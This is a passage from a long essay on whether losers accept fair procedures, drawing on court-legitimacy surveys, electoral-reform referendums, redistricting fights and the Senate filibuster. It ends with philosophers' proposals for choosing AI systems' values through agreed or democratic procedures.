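Courts are a harder test of losers' trust than elections, because losers can't expect to vote the judges out. In 1989 the political scientist James Gibson asked whether Americans accept unpopular Supreme Court rulings because they think the Court decides fairly. He used a 1987 national survey that asked people to name the political group they disliked most and imagine that it wanted to demonstrate in their neighbourhood. Respondents said whether they would try to stop the demonstration even by breaking the law, and whether they would still try if the Supreme Court allowed it.

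Gibson concluded that the Court's legitimacy helped people accept its decisions, but that their views of its procedures had little effect. Tyler and Rasinski (1991), in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy*, reanalysed his data and objected that he had put legitimacy and procedural fairness into the same equation. If people obey the Court because they think it legitimate, and think it legitimate because its procedures seem fair, then holding legitimacy constant hides the influence of fairness.

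Tyler and Rasinski found that seeing the Court as fair correlated 0.42 with seeing it as legitimate, and that seeing it as legitimate correlated 0.15 with accepting the ruling. If fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the correlation between fairness and acceptance should be 0.42 × 0.15, or about 0.06. It was 0.05, which they took as support for an indirect effect.

The predicted correlation is also 0.42 × 0.15 if reverence for the Court leads some people both to call its procedures fair and to obey it. Gibson's rejoinder raised this question of which belief causes which, and a single survey can't settle it. Either way, a correlation of 0.05 means that views of the Court's fairness account for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in acceptance. Tyler and Rasinski have a good case that fairness could matter indirectly, but on this measure it mattered very little.

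Responses varied little because the large majority of people were prepared to obey the law whatever they thought of the Court. Before they heard about the ruling, 14 percent said they were likely to try to stop the demonstration illegally, and 12 percent said so afterwards.

Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, tested cause and effect by varying the procedure themselves. Participants watched real footage of a police chase or an anti-abortion protest, then read a judge's opinion that either weighed both sides respectfully or was one-sided. In the first experiment, agreeing with the result had four times as much effect on how fair people thought the judge was as reading a balanced opinion did. In the second, it had ten times as much. Reading a balanced opinion did not increase support for courts in general.

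These figures may exaggerate how much more outcomes matter than procedures. Robinson and Evans chose the two cases because earlier studies had shown that people with different worldviews see different facts in them. Participants had also watched the events themselves, so they had less need of a judge, like Skitka's students who knew who had committed the murder.

### The Court before and after Dobbs

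Supreme Court justices have disagreed about what gives the Court legitimacy. When the Court declined to overrule its abortion precedent in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion warned that giving way to political pressure would make the Court look unprincipled and cost it legitimacy. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, Justice Samuel Alito's opinion dismissed this concern. Robinson and Evans read him as holding that a court earns legitimacy mainly by interpreting the Constitution correctly.

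The table shows how the share of each party with a favourable opinion of the Court changed across Pew's surveys. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 67% | 75% |
| January 2022 | 46% | 65% |
| August 2022, after *Dobbs* | 28% | 73% |
| August 2025 | 26% | 71% |

Democrats' opinion of the Supreme Court fell by 18 points in the months around the *Dobbs* ruling, while Republicans' rose by 8. Neither had changed much three years later. But Democrats' opinion had already fallen by 21 points before 2022, so *Dobbs* accounts for less than half of the total fall. During that earlier fall, Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and the Court let Texas enforce a ban on most abortions.

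Some Democrats also had a procedural complaint. In 2016 the Republican Senate refused to consider Barack Obama's nominee to the Court because an election was coming, and in 2020 it confirmed Barrett eight days before one. Someone who cares only about process could think less of the Court because of how its justices got their seats. The surveys can't separate this objection from anger about abortion, and many people probably felt both.

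People can have an unfavourable opinion of the Court and still think it has the right to decide. Researchers have long distinguished these two attitudes, and expected the Court's legitimacy to survive individual unpopular rulings. After *Dobbs*, Gibson concluded that the ruling had reduced the Court's legitimacy as well as its popularity, which challenged the theory he had helped to build.

### Changing what counts as democratic

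People who dislike a procedure's outcome may also change their idea of the procedure. The political scientist Suthan Krishnarajan tested this in *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023), with survey experiments in the United States and 22 democracies worldwide. He described politicians who pursued various policies, some by democratic means and some by breaking democratic rules. People tended to see undemocratic behaviour as more democratic when it served a policy they wanted, and to see democratic behaviour as somewhat undemocratic when it served a policy they opposed.

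Two people can define democracy the same way and apply the definition differently when a policy they care about is at stake. Agreement in other surveys therefore looks less secure. In Chu and colleagues' survey on what makes a country democratic, participants judged imaginary countries whose policies would never affect them, whereas Krishnarajan's participants had preferences about the policies.

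Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik studied what voters do when they recognise a violation of democratic principles. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), they asked Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates whose party, policies and conduct varied at random. Some candidates held an undemocratic position, such as that a governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed, or that the state should close polling stations in areas that support the other party. Graham and Svolik estimated that only about 3.5 percent of voters would realistically vote against their own side's candidate for holding such a position.

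The two studies suggest different problems. Graham and Svolik's voters may know that their candidate is breaking the rules and decide that taxes or abortion matter more. They still hold the same view of the procedure but won't give up much to protect it. Krishnarajan's participants avoid the choice by persuading themselves that nobody broke a rule. Telling voters about a violation might help in the second case, if they believed it, but voters in the first case already know about it.

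Both experiments used imaginary candidates, and an undemocratic position was only one of several facts about each, so participants may not have given it much thought. Voting for an undemocratic candidate can also be reasonable if the voter thinks the opponent would do more damage to democracy. And 3.5 percent is not trivial, because if that many voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 7 points, more than the popular-vote margin in either the 2020 or the 2024 presidential election. This check on undemocratic candidates works best where elections are close, and hardly at all where one party always wins.

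### How many losers refuse

Most losers comply even when they are unhappy. More than 74 million people voted for Trump in 2020. Most of them said afterwards that the election had been badly run, but only a few thousand took part in the attack on the Capitol. In October 2024, according to Pew, only 57 percent of Trump's supporters expected the coming election to be run well. He won it with about 77 million votes, so many people evidently voted in an election they didn't trust.

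Some losers also become more willing to compromise. *In Wake of Democrats’ Midterm Victory* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026) found that 53 percent of Republicans wanted Trump to try to work with Democratic leaders in Congress, even if it disappointed his voters, up from 37 percent that January. Among Democrats, who had just won, only 26 percent wanted their leaders to try to work with Trump.

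But some losers comply only because they have to. Many clinics stopped performing abortions after *Dobbs* because state laws threatened doctors with prison. Other losers comply from habit, as Hampshire thought, or because resistance seems hopeless.

When surveys ask directly about acceptance, the answers depend heavily on how they ask. In an experiment on local decisions described in *Pre-treatment, vignette, post-treatment*, 11 percent of people on the losing side said they were "not willing at all" to accept the decision when each answer had a verbal label. When the middle of the scale had only numbers, 28 percent chose the lowest answer.

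The American figures suggest that losers normally accept election results even without much enthusiasm for the procedure, but may stop accepting them when leaders say the rules were broken. A losing politician risks little by making this claim, and supporters who already suspect the other side have a reason to believe it. The claim is also harder to answer than an open rejection of elections, because the people making it say they are defending the rules. Republicans in the San Diego poll split about evenly on whether they trusted the 2026 count, though nearly all of them would presumably agree that whoever gets the most legal votes should win.

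## Referendums and rule changes in which voters and politicians choose the rules

Governments occasionally let voters choose new election rules in a referendum. In some ways, these referendums measure agreement about procedures better than surveys do, because voters choose between specific rules and know that the result will probably take effect. Researchers can also ask the same voters about their party, their principles and how well they understand the options.

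### Britain's vote on the alternative vote

In May 2011 British voters rejected the alternative vote (AV) by 68 to 32 percent, on a turnout of 42 percent. AV, also called the Hare system, transfers the votes of eliminated candidates. Neither governing party had wanted it. The Conservatives favoured first past the post, the British name for plurality, while the Liberal Democrats wanted proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their votes. They agreed to the referendum in their coalition deal after the 2010 election. The idea came from Labour, the party they had just replaced (Curtice 2013, *Politicians, voters and democracy*). Parliament rejected an amendment that would have offered voters three alternative systems.

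Whiteley, Clarke and colleagues (2011), in *Britain Says NO*, used a survey of more than 18,000 people, questioned both before and after the UK's 2011 referendum on the Alternative Vote. Among those who voted, 80 percent of Liberal Democrat supporters said Yes and 88 percent of Conservatives said No, while Labour supporters split 54 to 46 in favour. A randomly chosen Conservative voter and a randomly chosen Liberal Democrat voter therefore had a 27 percent chance of voting the same way.

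The same team used these data to compare party with other influences. The table, from *Leader Heuristics, Political Knowledge and Voting in Britain's AV Referendum* (Clarke, Sanders and colleagues, 2012), shows how much the probability of a Yes vote changes as each factor goes from its lowest to its highest value, with the others held constant.

| Factor | Change in probability of voting Yes |
|---|---|
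| Thinking AV has more benefits and fewer costs | 0.98 |
| Support for proportional representation | 0.70 |
| Attachment to the monarchy and the established church | −0.39 |
| Liking Clegg (Liberal Democrat), Miliband (Labour) or Cameron (Conservative) | 0.24, 0.19 or −0.22 |
| Education | 0.13 |
| Knowledge of the electoral system | 0.08 |
| Being a Liberal Democrat or a Conservative | 0.07 or −0.08 |

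Party seems to matter very little in this analysis, which probably understates its effect. The first factor combines answers to statements such as that AV is fairer or gives small parties too much influence. Someone who followed her party would tend to give answers that matched her vote, and the analysis would then attribute the effect of party to her opinion of AV. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that voters' views of the leaders may shape their views of costs and benefits. The raw party split probably overstates the effect of party, since some people support the Liberal Democrats because they already want a proportional system.

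Voters' principles were also less settled than the 0.70 suggests. In the survey, 42 percent favoured proportional representation and 30 percent opposed it. But 44 percent said it mattered more for one party to win a majority than for seats to match votes, and 37 percent said the reverse.

In a poll just over a week before the vote, 51 percent of respondents said they understood AV only partly or not at all. Whiteley and colleagues suggest that unsure voters tend to choose the existing system. Support for AV rose from 24 percent among those who scored lowest on a quiz about politics to 48 percent among those who scored highest. Ignorance may therefore have widened the defeat, but even the best-informed group was almost evenly divided.

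### New Zealand and British Columbia

New Zealanders voted to change their electoral system in 1993. In 1978 and 1981 the National Party had won a majority of seats with fewer votes than Labour, and in 1986 a royal commission recommended a mixed-member proportional system. Under this system, each voter has one vote for a local member and another for a party, and the party votes largely determine each party's total number of seats. In a consultative referendum in 1992, 85 percent voted for change and 70 percent chose this system from four alternatives. But in the binding vote a year later, the new system won by only 54 to 46 percent.

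Turnout was much higher in the second vote, so the two electorates were different. The question was also more specific, which has reduced agreement in other cases. Party interest played a part too, since supporters of small parties were keener on the new system than National's supporters were. The Alliance, one of those small parties, won 18 percent of the vote in the 1993 election but only two of the 99 seats.

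Support for the new system fell in the late 1990s after a long and unpopular coalition negotiation, but 58 percent voted to keep it in a 2011 referendum. National's leader, John Key, preferred a less proportional system. His party won 47 percent of the vote that day, but only 42 percent voted for change, so some National voters must not have followed him.

British Columbia asked a group of citizens to propose a voting system before holding a referendum. Gordon Campbell's Liberals lost the province's 1996 election despite winning the most votes, and he promised a citizens' assembly on electoral reform. He kept the promise even after the existing system gave his party 77 of the 79 seats in 2001. The assembly had 160 members, chosen by lot from people willing to serve, and spent most of 2004 studying voting systems, holding public hearings and debating.

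The members voted 123 to 31 for the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts with several seats, over a mixed-member system. They then voted 146 to 7 to recommend it to the public, which was much less united.

| Vote | For change | Chance that two voters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly's recommendation, 2004 | 95% | 0.91 |
| Referendum on the assembly's proposal, 2005 | 58% | 0.51 |
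| Second referendum on the same proposal, 2009 | 39% | 0.52 |
| Referendum on proportional representation, 2018 | 39% | 0.53 |

The 2005 proposal failed because the government required 60 percent of the vote. By 2009, a public subsidy was funding campaigns on both sides, and support for the same proposal had fallen by almost 19 percentage points.

Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and their colleagues found that many voters knew little about the proposal during the 2005 campaign, and that voters were more likely to support it if they knew ordinary people had written it. These voters seem to have trusted the assembly's judgment without studying the systems themselves, and by 2009 memories of the assembly had faded. Party can't fully explain the 2018 result either. The governing New Democrats and the Greens supported proportional representation and together had won 57 percent of the vote a year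 earlier, though turnout was much lower in the referendum.

The assembly's near-unanimity partly reflects decision acceptance, because most of the 31 members who had preferred the mixed system later endorsed the winner. Its members had also volunteered and spent months together learning from the same experts, and they had no seats to lose. The province's experience suggests that such people can agree on a specific voting rule, but that their agreement is hard to pass on to voters who didn't take part.

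### Ranked-choice voting in American states

Americans call the alternative vote ranked-choice voting. In 2024 several states voted on proposals to adopt it, usually combined with primaries open to all candidates and voters. All of the proposals failed, with about 70 percent against in Idaho, 58 percent in Oregon, 54 percent in Colorado and 53 percent in Nevada. Nevada voters had approved the same constitutional amendment with 53 percent in 2022, but the state's constitution requires voters to approve an amendment twice. Washington, D.C. adopted ranked-choice voting in 2024.

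Alaska already used ranked choice voting. Reason's *Alaska Keeps Ranked Choice Voting by Razor-Thin Margin* (2024) reports that 50.6 percent of voters approved it in 2020, and that Republicans turned against it after its first use, in a 2022 special election for the US House. The Democrat Mary Peltola had 40.2 percent of first choices, ahead of the Republicans Sarah Palin with 31.2 percent and Nick Begich with 28.5 percent. After Begich was eliminated, Peltola beat Palin. Senator Tom Cotton called the system "a scam to rig elections" because 60 percent had voted for a Republican.

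Cotton had a point, but it doesn't support the rule that Republicans wanted to restore. Ballot records show that Begich, like C in the example with 100 voters, was the Condorcet winner. But plurality voting would also have elected Peltola if voters' first choices had been the same. Returning to party primaries would have left only one Republican on the ballot, who might have been Palin.

Begich defeated Peltola under the same system in November 2024. On the same day, an attempt to repeal the system failed by 743 votes, according to KTOO's *The recount is over. Alaska will keep ranked choice voting* (2024). About 55 percent of Alaskan voters chose Trump, so some of them must have voted to keep the system. In *Alaskans Keep Their Model Election System*, written for an organisation that supports the system, Lee (2024) credits the repeal's failure to moderate Republicans such as Senator Lisa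 Murkowski, who had benefited from the system and defended it against their own party.

Alaskans voted against repeal again in November 2026. Begich, Governor Mike Dunleavy and Trump all supported repeal (Mueller 2026, *Alaskans vote to keep ranked choice voting, open primaries*). Begich still opposed the system after winning under it, which is some evidence that he had reasons beyond his own immediate advantage. But he may have expected to do better in a Republican primary, where he would not need to appeal to moderates.

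Neither Alaskan vote was a clean test of opinion about voting rules. The 2026 measure would also have repealed rules on disclosing campaign donors. KYUK's *Early results show Alaskans rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting* (2026) reports that by late October opponents of repeal had raised $10.4 million and the main supporters of repeal nearly $2.6 million.

### Setting aside an independent map

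Californians took redistricting, the drawing of electoral boundaries, away from their legislature. Just under 51 percent of voters chose in 2008 to have an independent commission draw state legislative districts, and 61 percent chose in 2010 to have it draw congressional districts as well. The Democratic Party, which controlled the legislature, opposed both measures.

In August 2025, at Trump's urging, Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional map to gain up to five seats. California's Democrats responded with a map designed to gain five for their party, and asked voters to approve using it instead of the redistricting commission's map through the 2030 election. That November, 64 percent voted yes. In polls before the vote, about nine in ten Democrats supported the change and about nine in ten Republicans opposed it, so a randomly chosen Democrat and Republican had about an 18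 percent chance of agreeing.

Yet in a poll for Politico that August, 64 percent of Californians wanted to keep the independent commission and 36 percent wanted to return the job to legislators. If the poll accurately described the people who voted in November, at least 28 percent of them (64 + 64 − 100) supported the commission and still voted to set its map aside. Most Yes voters told pollsters they wanted to counter Republican redistricting elsewhere or oppose Trump, and many still favoured nonpartisan commissions in principle.

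Some politicians held to the principle even when it hurt their party. Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican governor who championed the commission in 2008, opposed the new map. His stance helped Republicans in California, but he had also campaigned for an independent commission in Michigan, where Republicans drew the districts.

Virginia made a similar change by a much narrower margin. In 2020, 66 percent of voters approved a bipartisan redistricting commission. In April 2026, 51.7 percent voted to let the Democratic legislature draw congressional districts until 2030. Artvoice's *Virginia Election Results Show Voters Approved Redistricting Plan But Republicans Are Suing* (2026) reports that the planned map would have favoured Democrats in 10 of the 11 districts, up from the six they held. The measure passed by about 3 points, although the Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, had won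 by 15 points a few months earlier. Some Democrats may have been reluctant to abandon the commission, or the two elections may have attracted different voters.

The Virginia Supreme Court then annulled the result by four votes to three. The state constitution requires the legislature to approve an amendment twice, with an election in between. Legislators first approved this one on 31 October 2025, when more than 1.3 million Virginians had already voted early, as Highland County Press' *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down redistricting amendment vote* (2026) reports. The majority held that this broke the rules. According to JURIST's *Virginia Supreme Court strikes down voter-approved partisan redistricting amendment* (2026), the dissenting judges replied that an election takes place on a single day. The outcome of a vote about who draws districts thus depended on how judges interpreted "election"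 in the rule for amending the constitution.

Three more states voted on redistricting in November 2026. Maryland approved an amendment that makes it easier for Democrats to redraw the map and remove the state's only Republican district. Colorado, where about 71 percent of voters had approved an independent redistricting commission in 2018, rejected a ban on congressional maps that deliberately favour a party. Missouri, which Trump won by about 18 points in 2024, rejected a map that Republicans had drawn to gain a seat. Party interest might explain the results in Maryland and Colorado, but it does not explain Missouri's well, even in a bad year for Republicans.

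### Parties choosing electoral systems

Political scientists have usually explained electoral systems by the interests of the parties that adopt them. Carles Boix (1999) argued that governing parties in early twentieth-century Europe kept plurality rules where socialist parties were weak or where one older party could unite the opposition to them. Where socialists were strong and the older parties evenly matched, the governing parties adopted proportional representation to avoid being wiped out. Kenneth Benoit (2004) proposed more generally that a system changes when a party or coalition expects to win more seats under a different one and has the power to adopt it. Josep Colomer (2005) argued that countries usually had several parties before they adopted proportional representation, so having several parties was more a cause of the system than a result of it.

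Britain in 2010 shows how the argument works.

| Party | Share of votes | Seats won, out of 650 | Seats in proportion to votes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 36% | 306 | 235 |
| Labour | 29% | 258 | 190 |
| Liberal Democrat | 23% | 57 | 150 |

Of these three, only the Liberal Democrats stood to gain from proportional representation, and they couldn't pass it alone. They got a referendum on AV instead, which keeps single-member districts and helps small parties much less. The theory explains this bargain well. It works less well for New Zealand, where voters adopted a system that most members of parliament in both large parties disliked, and it doesn't explain why Campbell kept his promise after winning 77 seats.

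In a 2006 article, Shaun Bowler, Todd Donovan and Jeffrey Karp used surveys of politicians in several countries to test whether values as well as self-interest affect support for changing electoral rules. They found that self-interest mattered, but so did ideology and attitudes towards democracy. However, someone who joins a small party may already value proportionality, so a survey can't fully separate self-interest from values.

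### The Senate filibuster

The US Senate requires a three-fifths vote to end debate on most bills, so 41 of the 100 senators can block a bill by filibuster. A majority can bypass the formal requirements for changing Senate rules by voting to set a new precedent, which is called the nuclear option. Democrats used it in 2013 to remove the 60-vote threshold for most presidential nominees, and Republicans extended the change to Supreme Court nominees in 2017.

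Senators' positions on the legislative filibuster often depend on which party holds the majority. In April 2017, 61 senators from both parties signed a letter defending it. In January 2022, with Democrats in the majority, 48 senators voted to weaken it for a voting-rights bill, including many Democrats who had signed the letter. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican who had long defended the filibuster, came to support ending it during his party's 2026 push for a bill requiring voters to prove citizenship, according to the conservative site RedState's *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement* (2026). Townhall's *We All Know Dems Want to Nuke This Procedural Hurdle From Orbit* (2026) quotes Roy Cooper, a Democrat elected that November, as saying he supported the filibuster "right now because it protects us from bad legislation".

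But majorities have also declined to end it when they could. Republican senators refused Trump in 2025 and again in 2026. KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026) explains that senators expect to be in the minority again and want the same protection then. This is the veil of uncertainty working in an actual legislature. Suppose that, when one party controls the whole government, it is her own party a share *q* of the time, and that an unwanted law hurts her *r* times as much as the blocking of a wanted one. Ending the filibuster benefits her only if *q* > (1 − *q*) × *r*, which means

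*q* > *r* / (1 + *r*)

If *r* is 1.5, she should want to end the filibuster only if she expects her party to have control more than 60 percent of the time. Trump argued in effect that ending it would raise *q*, since Republicans could then pass laws that helped them win elections. "We're not gonna lose power," he told CBS, according to The Independent's *Trump admits Republicans 'likely' to lose midterms unless they end Senate filibuster* (2025). Most Republican senators seem to have been less confident, and in November 2026 they lost their majority.

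Democrats won 56 seats, enough to abolish the filibuster but short of the 60 votes needed to overcome one. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, said the caucus would soon discuss abolishing it. John Thune, the Republican leader, warned that doing so would "permanently change the country". He had previously refused to abolish the rule himself, so his position hadn't changed, but it now also served his party.

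Mesa (2026) notes in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that Trump can veto Democratic bills until January 2029, so ending the filibuster now would gain Democrats little. It would also let Republicans pass laws by simple majority if they won full control in 2028. Senators who care only about results therefore have the same reason to wait as senators who revere the institution. The better test of their principles will come when one party controls the presidency and both chambers.

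Agreement on smaller changes may be easier. In October 2026, before the election that would decide the next majority, the Democrat Jeff Merkley and the Republican Steve Daines proposed a package that keeps the 60-vote threshold but shortens the delay after senators vote to end debate. The package needs 67 votes.

### Answering the other side's breach

People who change a rule to their own advantage often say their opponents broke it first. Spanberger called Virginia's new map a temporary response to other states and said it would preserve the state's fair process for the future. This defence has some force, because a rule that binds only one side isn't the rule voters agreed to, and a party that keeps to it while its rival doesn't may lose the national power it needs to restore the rule. Someone can consistently rank commissions everywhere first, partisan maps everywhere second, and partisan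 maps only in the other side's states last.

Retaliation can restore the balance between parties, but it doesn't give representation back to the voters who lost it, and it unfairly takes representation from voters in another state. Before the changes, Republicans held 9 of California's 52 seats and 25 of Texas's 38. The new maps were designed to give them 4 in California and 30 in Texas, which would keep their total at 34. Republicans in California, where Trump won 38 percent of the vote in 2024, would then have 8 percent of the seats, and Democrats in Texas, where Kamala Harris won 42 percent, would have 21 percent.

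The defence is also easy to abuse, because each side can usually find an earlier breach by the other. Texas Republicans pointed to maps that Democrats had drawn in states such as Illinois. Ron Johnson, a Republican senator, relied on a breach that had not yet happened. He argued for ending the filibuster because Democrats were sure to do so once they won a majority. "So we better beat them to the punch," he said, as Mason, Slattery and Morgan (2025) report in *Senate Republicans brush off Trump's push to end filibuster*. Anyone can make this argument at any time, so we can't use it to tell a principled response from an ordinary grab for power.

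A response to an actual breach is more credible if it goes no further than the breach, expires on a fixed date and wins the consent of the people whose rule it suspends. California's map meets these conditions better than most, since voters approved it and the commission is due to draw the next one after the 2030 census. But the majority that approved it stood to gain, and nearly all the Republicans who stood to lose opposed it. A survey could test how much of the support was principled by describing the same breach and response to two groups of voters, with the parties reversed for one group.

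## Attempts to set AI values by an agreed procedure

Several philosophers have proposed that AI developers look for a fair way to choose their systems' values instead of looking for the right ones. When Alaskans voted on ranked-choice voting, state law already specified who could vote and how many votes the measure needed. A company that builds an AI system for people in dozens of countries has no such law for deciding how the system should respond to questions about abortion or religion, and its users don't share a government or a morality.

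### What people would have to agree on

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2020 article that even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't prove it to everybody else, and that building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably reject it. He concluded that the task is to find principles for AI that people widely regard as fair, and he described three ways to do this.

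One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred and others because rights have a good record of protecting welfare. This is agreement about substantive values, and fewer people share it as the rights become more demanding. Most people accept that nobody should suffer violence, but that principle gives an AI system little guidance about which goals to pursue. Rights to goods such as health care would give it more guidance, but they have less support.

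Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 codes of ethics for AI in 2019 and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed over what these principles meant and how to apply them. Fairness, for example, may mean unbiased decisions to one person and a fair share of the profits to another. Companies had written more of the codes than any other group, and few codes came from Africa or South America.

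Gabriel's second way is to choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, which Weidinger and colleagues later tried with their tree-harvesting game. People don't have to agree on the principles in advance, but they have to accept that such a choice shows what is fair. The third way is to vote on the principles after public discussion. Gabriel thought a vote could make the principles binding, because people would actually have endorsed them.

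*A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) relies more heavily on procedure. Gabriel and Keeling criticise two common standards for AI systems, that they should follow human intentions and that they should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither standard gives enough guidance when several people are involved or takes seriously the need to justify a system to everyone it affects. For example, an assistant that writes a landlord's letters also affects the tenant. They propose that AI systems should instead follow principles that result from fair processes.

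This requires more of people than the search for an overlapping consensus does. Someone who dislikes a principle is supposed to accept it because of how it was chosen, but in the Swedish experiments, the way a decision was made had little effect on whether people accepted it when they disliked it. Gabriel and Keeling could answer that their claim is about which principles developers can justify to the public, and that people sometimes resent a justified decision.

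In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people with a stake in it. A tutoring system and a medical one could follow different standards. The paper rejects the idea of adding up everybody's preferences and training one powerful system to satisfy the total.

| Proposal | What people have to agree on |
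|---|---|
| Gabriel's overlapping consensus | The principles themselves, though for different reasons |
| Gabriel's veil of ignorance | That an impartial choice shows what is fair, and how to make one |
| Gabriel's vote on principles | Who votes, on what, and by which rule |
| Gabriel and Keeling's fair process | Which processes are fair enough to justify their results |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' negotiated standards | What each system's role requires, and who has a stake in it |

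Only the first proposal does without agreement on a procedure, and it needs agreement on values instead.

### The decisions that come before a vote

Gabriel noted that a vote on principles would raise further questions about which voting rule and forum to use, and whether individuals or states should take part. He added that the paradoxes of social choice could then return and lead to a regress.

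Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, explained this difficulty more fully in a 2020 article on social choice and AI. He criticized proposals including *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and were wiser. Baum argued that society has no single view for a system to discover. Designers first have to settle *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how to find out what those views are) and *aggregation* (how to combine them). They can't leave these questions to the system, because it needs the answers before it can work out what society wants.

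Who gets a vote can by itself reverse a result. If 70 percent of Americans and 30 percent of Indians wanted an assistant to criticise religions freely, the proposal would have majority support in the United States but not in the two countries combined, because India has about 1.45 billion people and the United States about 340 million.

| Who has standing | Support for free criticism |
|---|---|
| Americans only | 70% |
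| Everyone in both countries, counted equally | 38% |
| Each country, with one vote | A tie |

Americans and Indians who can predict these results have the same reason to disagree about who should vote as they do about religion. Choosing the voters therefore repeats the original dispute, much as the 100 voters repeated theirs when they voted on voting rules.

People who accept Gabriel's approach can also disagree about what fairness requires. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that starts from his view, adds the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in automated decisions. If one person's claim is three times as strong as each of two others, the two weaker claims win an equal vote, but a lottery weighted by strength would give the strongest claim a three in five chance. Anyone who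 thinks fairness means equal votes would call that lottery unfair.

### Whether a democratic process can justify the result

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) ask what a democratic process is supposed to add. They start from the fact that people disagree not only about what is right, but also about whether moral questions have right answers, whether the answers are the same for everyone and how anybody could know them. They call the second kind of disagreement *metanormative*. If a developer could prove that its values were correct, the proof would justify building them in. Since nobody can, supporters of a democratic process hope that the consent of the people affected will justify the choice of values instead.

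The main reason to want a justification is that a system's values can restrict what people do. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an assistant that refuses to buy meat. They argue that someone who wants to use this example to show that democracy is better than leaving the choice to moral experts has to establish four claims:

- The refusal can coerce the user.
- This coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic process could justify it.
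- Experts could not prevent or justify it.

They find problems with all four. Whether the refusal coerces anyone depends on the alternatives. A user who can easily switch assistants or go to a shop is no more coerced than the customer of a vegan supermarket, but if everybody has to shop through the same assistant, the refusal takes away a real freedom. Experts could therefore avoid coercing people if there were always several systems with different values to choose from.

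The third claim runs into the regress again. Any recognisably democratic process rests on assumptions, for example that votes should be equal and that discussion should include everybody, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject them. Someone who thinks religious scholars should settle moral questions has no reason to accept a result just because everyone had an equal vote. Steingrüber and Baum call this the "bootstrapping problem". They also worry that the rules everyone can agree on will be too minimal to regulate an AI system. Someone would then have to add the missing rules, and people who didn't agree to them could again complain of coercion.

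The fourth claim is doubtful because experts have methods for acting when they don't know which moral view is right. One method, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", weights each moral view by how likely it is to be true. Suppose the experts think there is a 70 percent chance that buying meat is fine and a 30 percent chance that it is seriously wrong. If a needless refusal is a loss of 2 and a wrongful purchase is a loss of 10, refusing has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and buying has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the assistant should refuse even though the experts think buying meat is probably fine.

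But the experts had to choose the 70 percent and decide that one mistake is five times as bad as the other. People who disagree about meat will dispute both numbers, so they would also need to agree on the method. Steingrüber and Baum similarly say that the method's results are only as well justified as the method itself. They conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and suggest combining the two, with safeguards against a few similar systems dominating the market.

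LaCroix (2026) raises another objection in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He interprets Gabriel and Keeling as saying that people need to agree only on a decision procedure they regard as legitimate. He doubts that any real institution could be completely legitimate, because people with more power, expertise and information will have more influence over how a system turns out.

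Unequal influence doesn't rule out agreement on a procedure, since people accept parliaments in which rich donors have more influence than they do. But it matters a great deal when one party can set up the procedure alone, as an AI company can.

LaCroix also points out that an agreed procedure doesn't ensure the system will do what people agreed on. His main example is predictive policing. Residents might agree by a fair vote that the police should use AI to reduce crime. Developers can't observe future crime, so they train the system on past arrests, which largely reflect where the police have patrolled. The system then sends more officers to the neighbourhoods they already patrolled most, and the new arrests seem to confirm its predictions. He thinks fair processes can reduce conflict over who has authority but can't solve this kind of problem.

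### What the proponents can answer

In reply to the regress, Gabriel agrees with the economist Amartya Sen that no perfect way of combining individual views is likely to exist. He thinks people can compare imperfect ones through democratic discussion. This is a good answer to anyone who would reject every voting rule because of Arrow's theorem, but a weaker one to Seth Baum, since someone still has to decide who joins the discussion.

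A better answer is that the regress affects every alternative too. A company that relies on experts has to choose them, and one that writes the values itself has appointed itself. Baum acknowledged that approaches that don't combine people's views also face questions of standing, such as whether future generations count. By this reasoning, a public process only has to be better than a private choice, not beyond dispute. That may be enough to recommend consulting the public, but it means giving up the stronger hope that people on both sides already agree on the process.

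Gabriel has since looked for a way to choose principles that depends less on counting votes. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest that impartial deliberation could identify such principles. Their comment builds on contractualism, the idea that the right principles are those people could agree to. Impartial deliberation should reduce conflicts of interest, but Rawls and Harsanyi both tried to be impartial and reached different principles.

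Letting people choose among several systems reduces how much they could lose from any one of them. Cohen made the same argument about guaranteeing freedom of worship, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal for many systems shares this advantage. But tenants can't choose their landlord's assistant or job applicants the system that reads their applications. Some rules, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons, also fail unless every system follows them.

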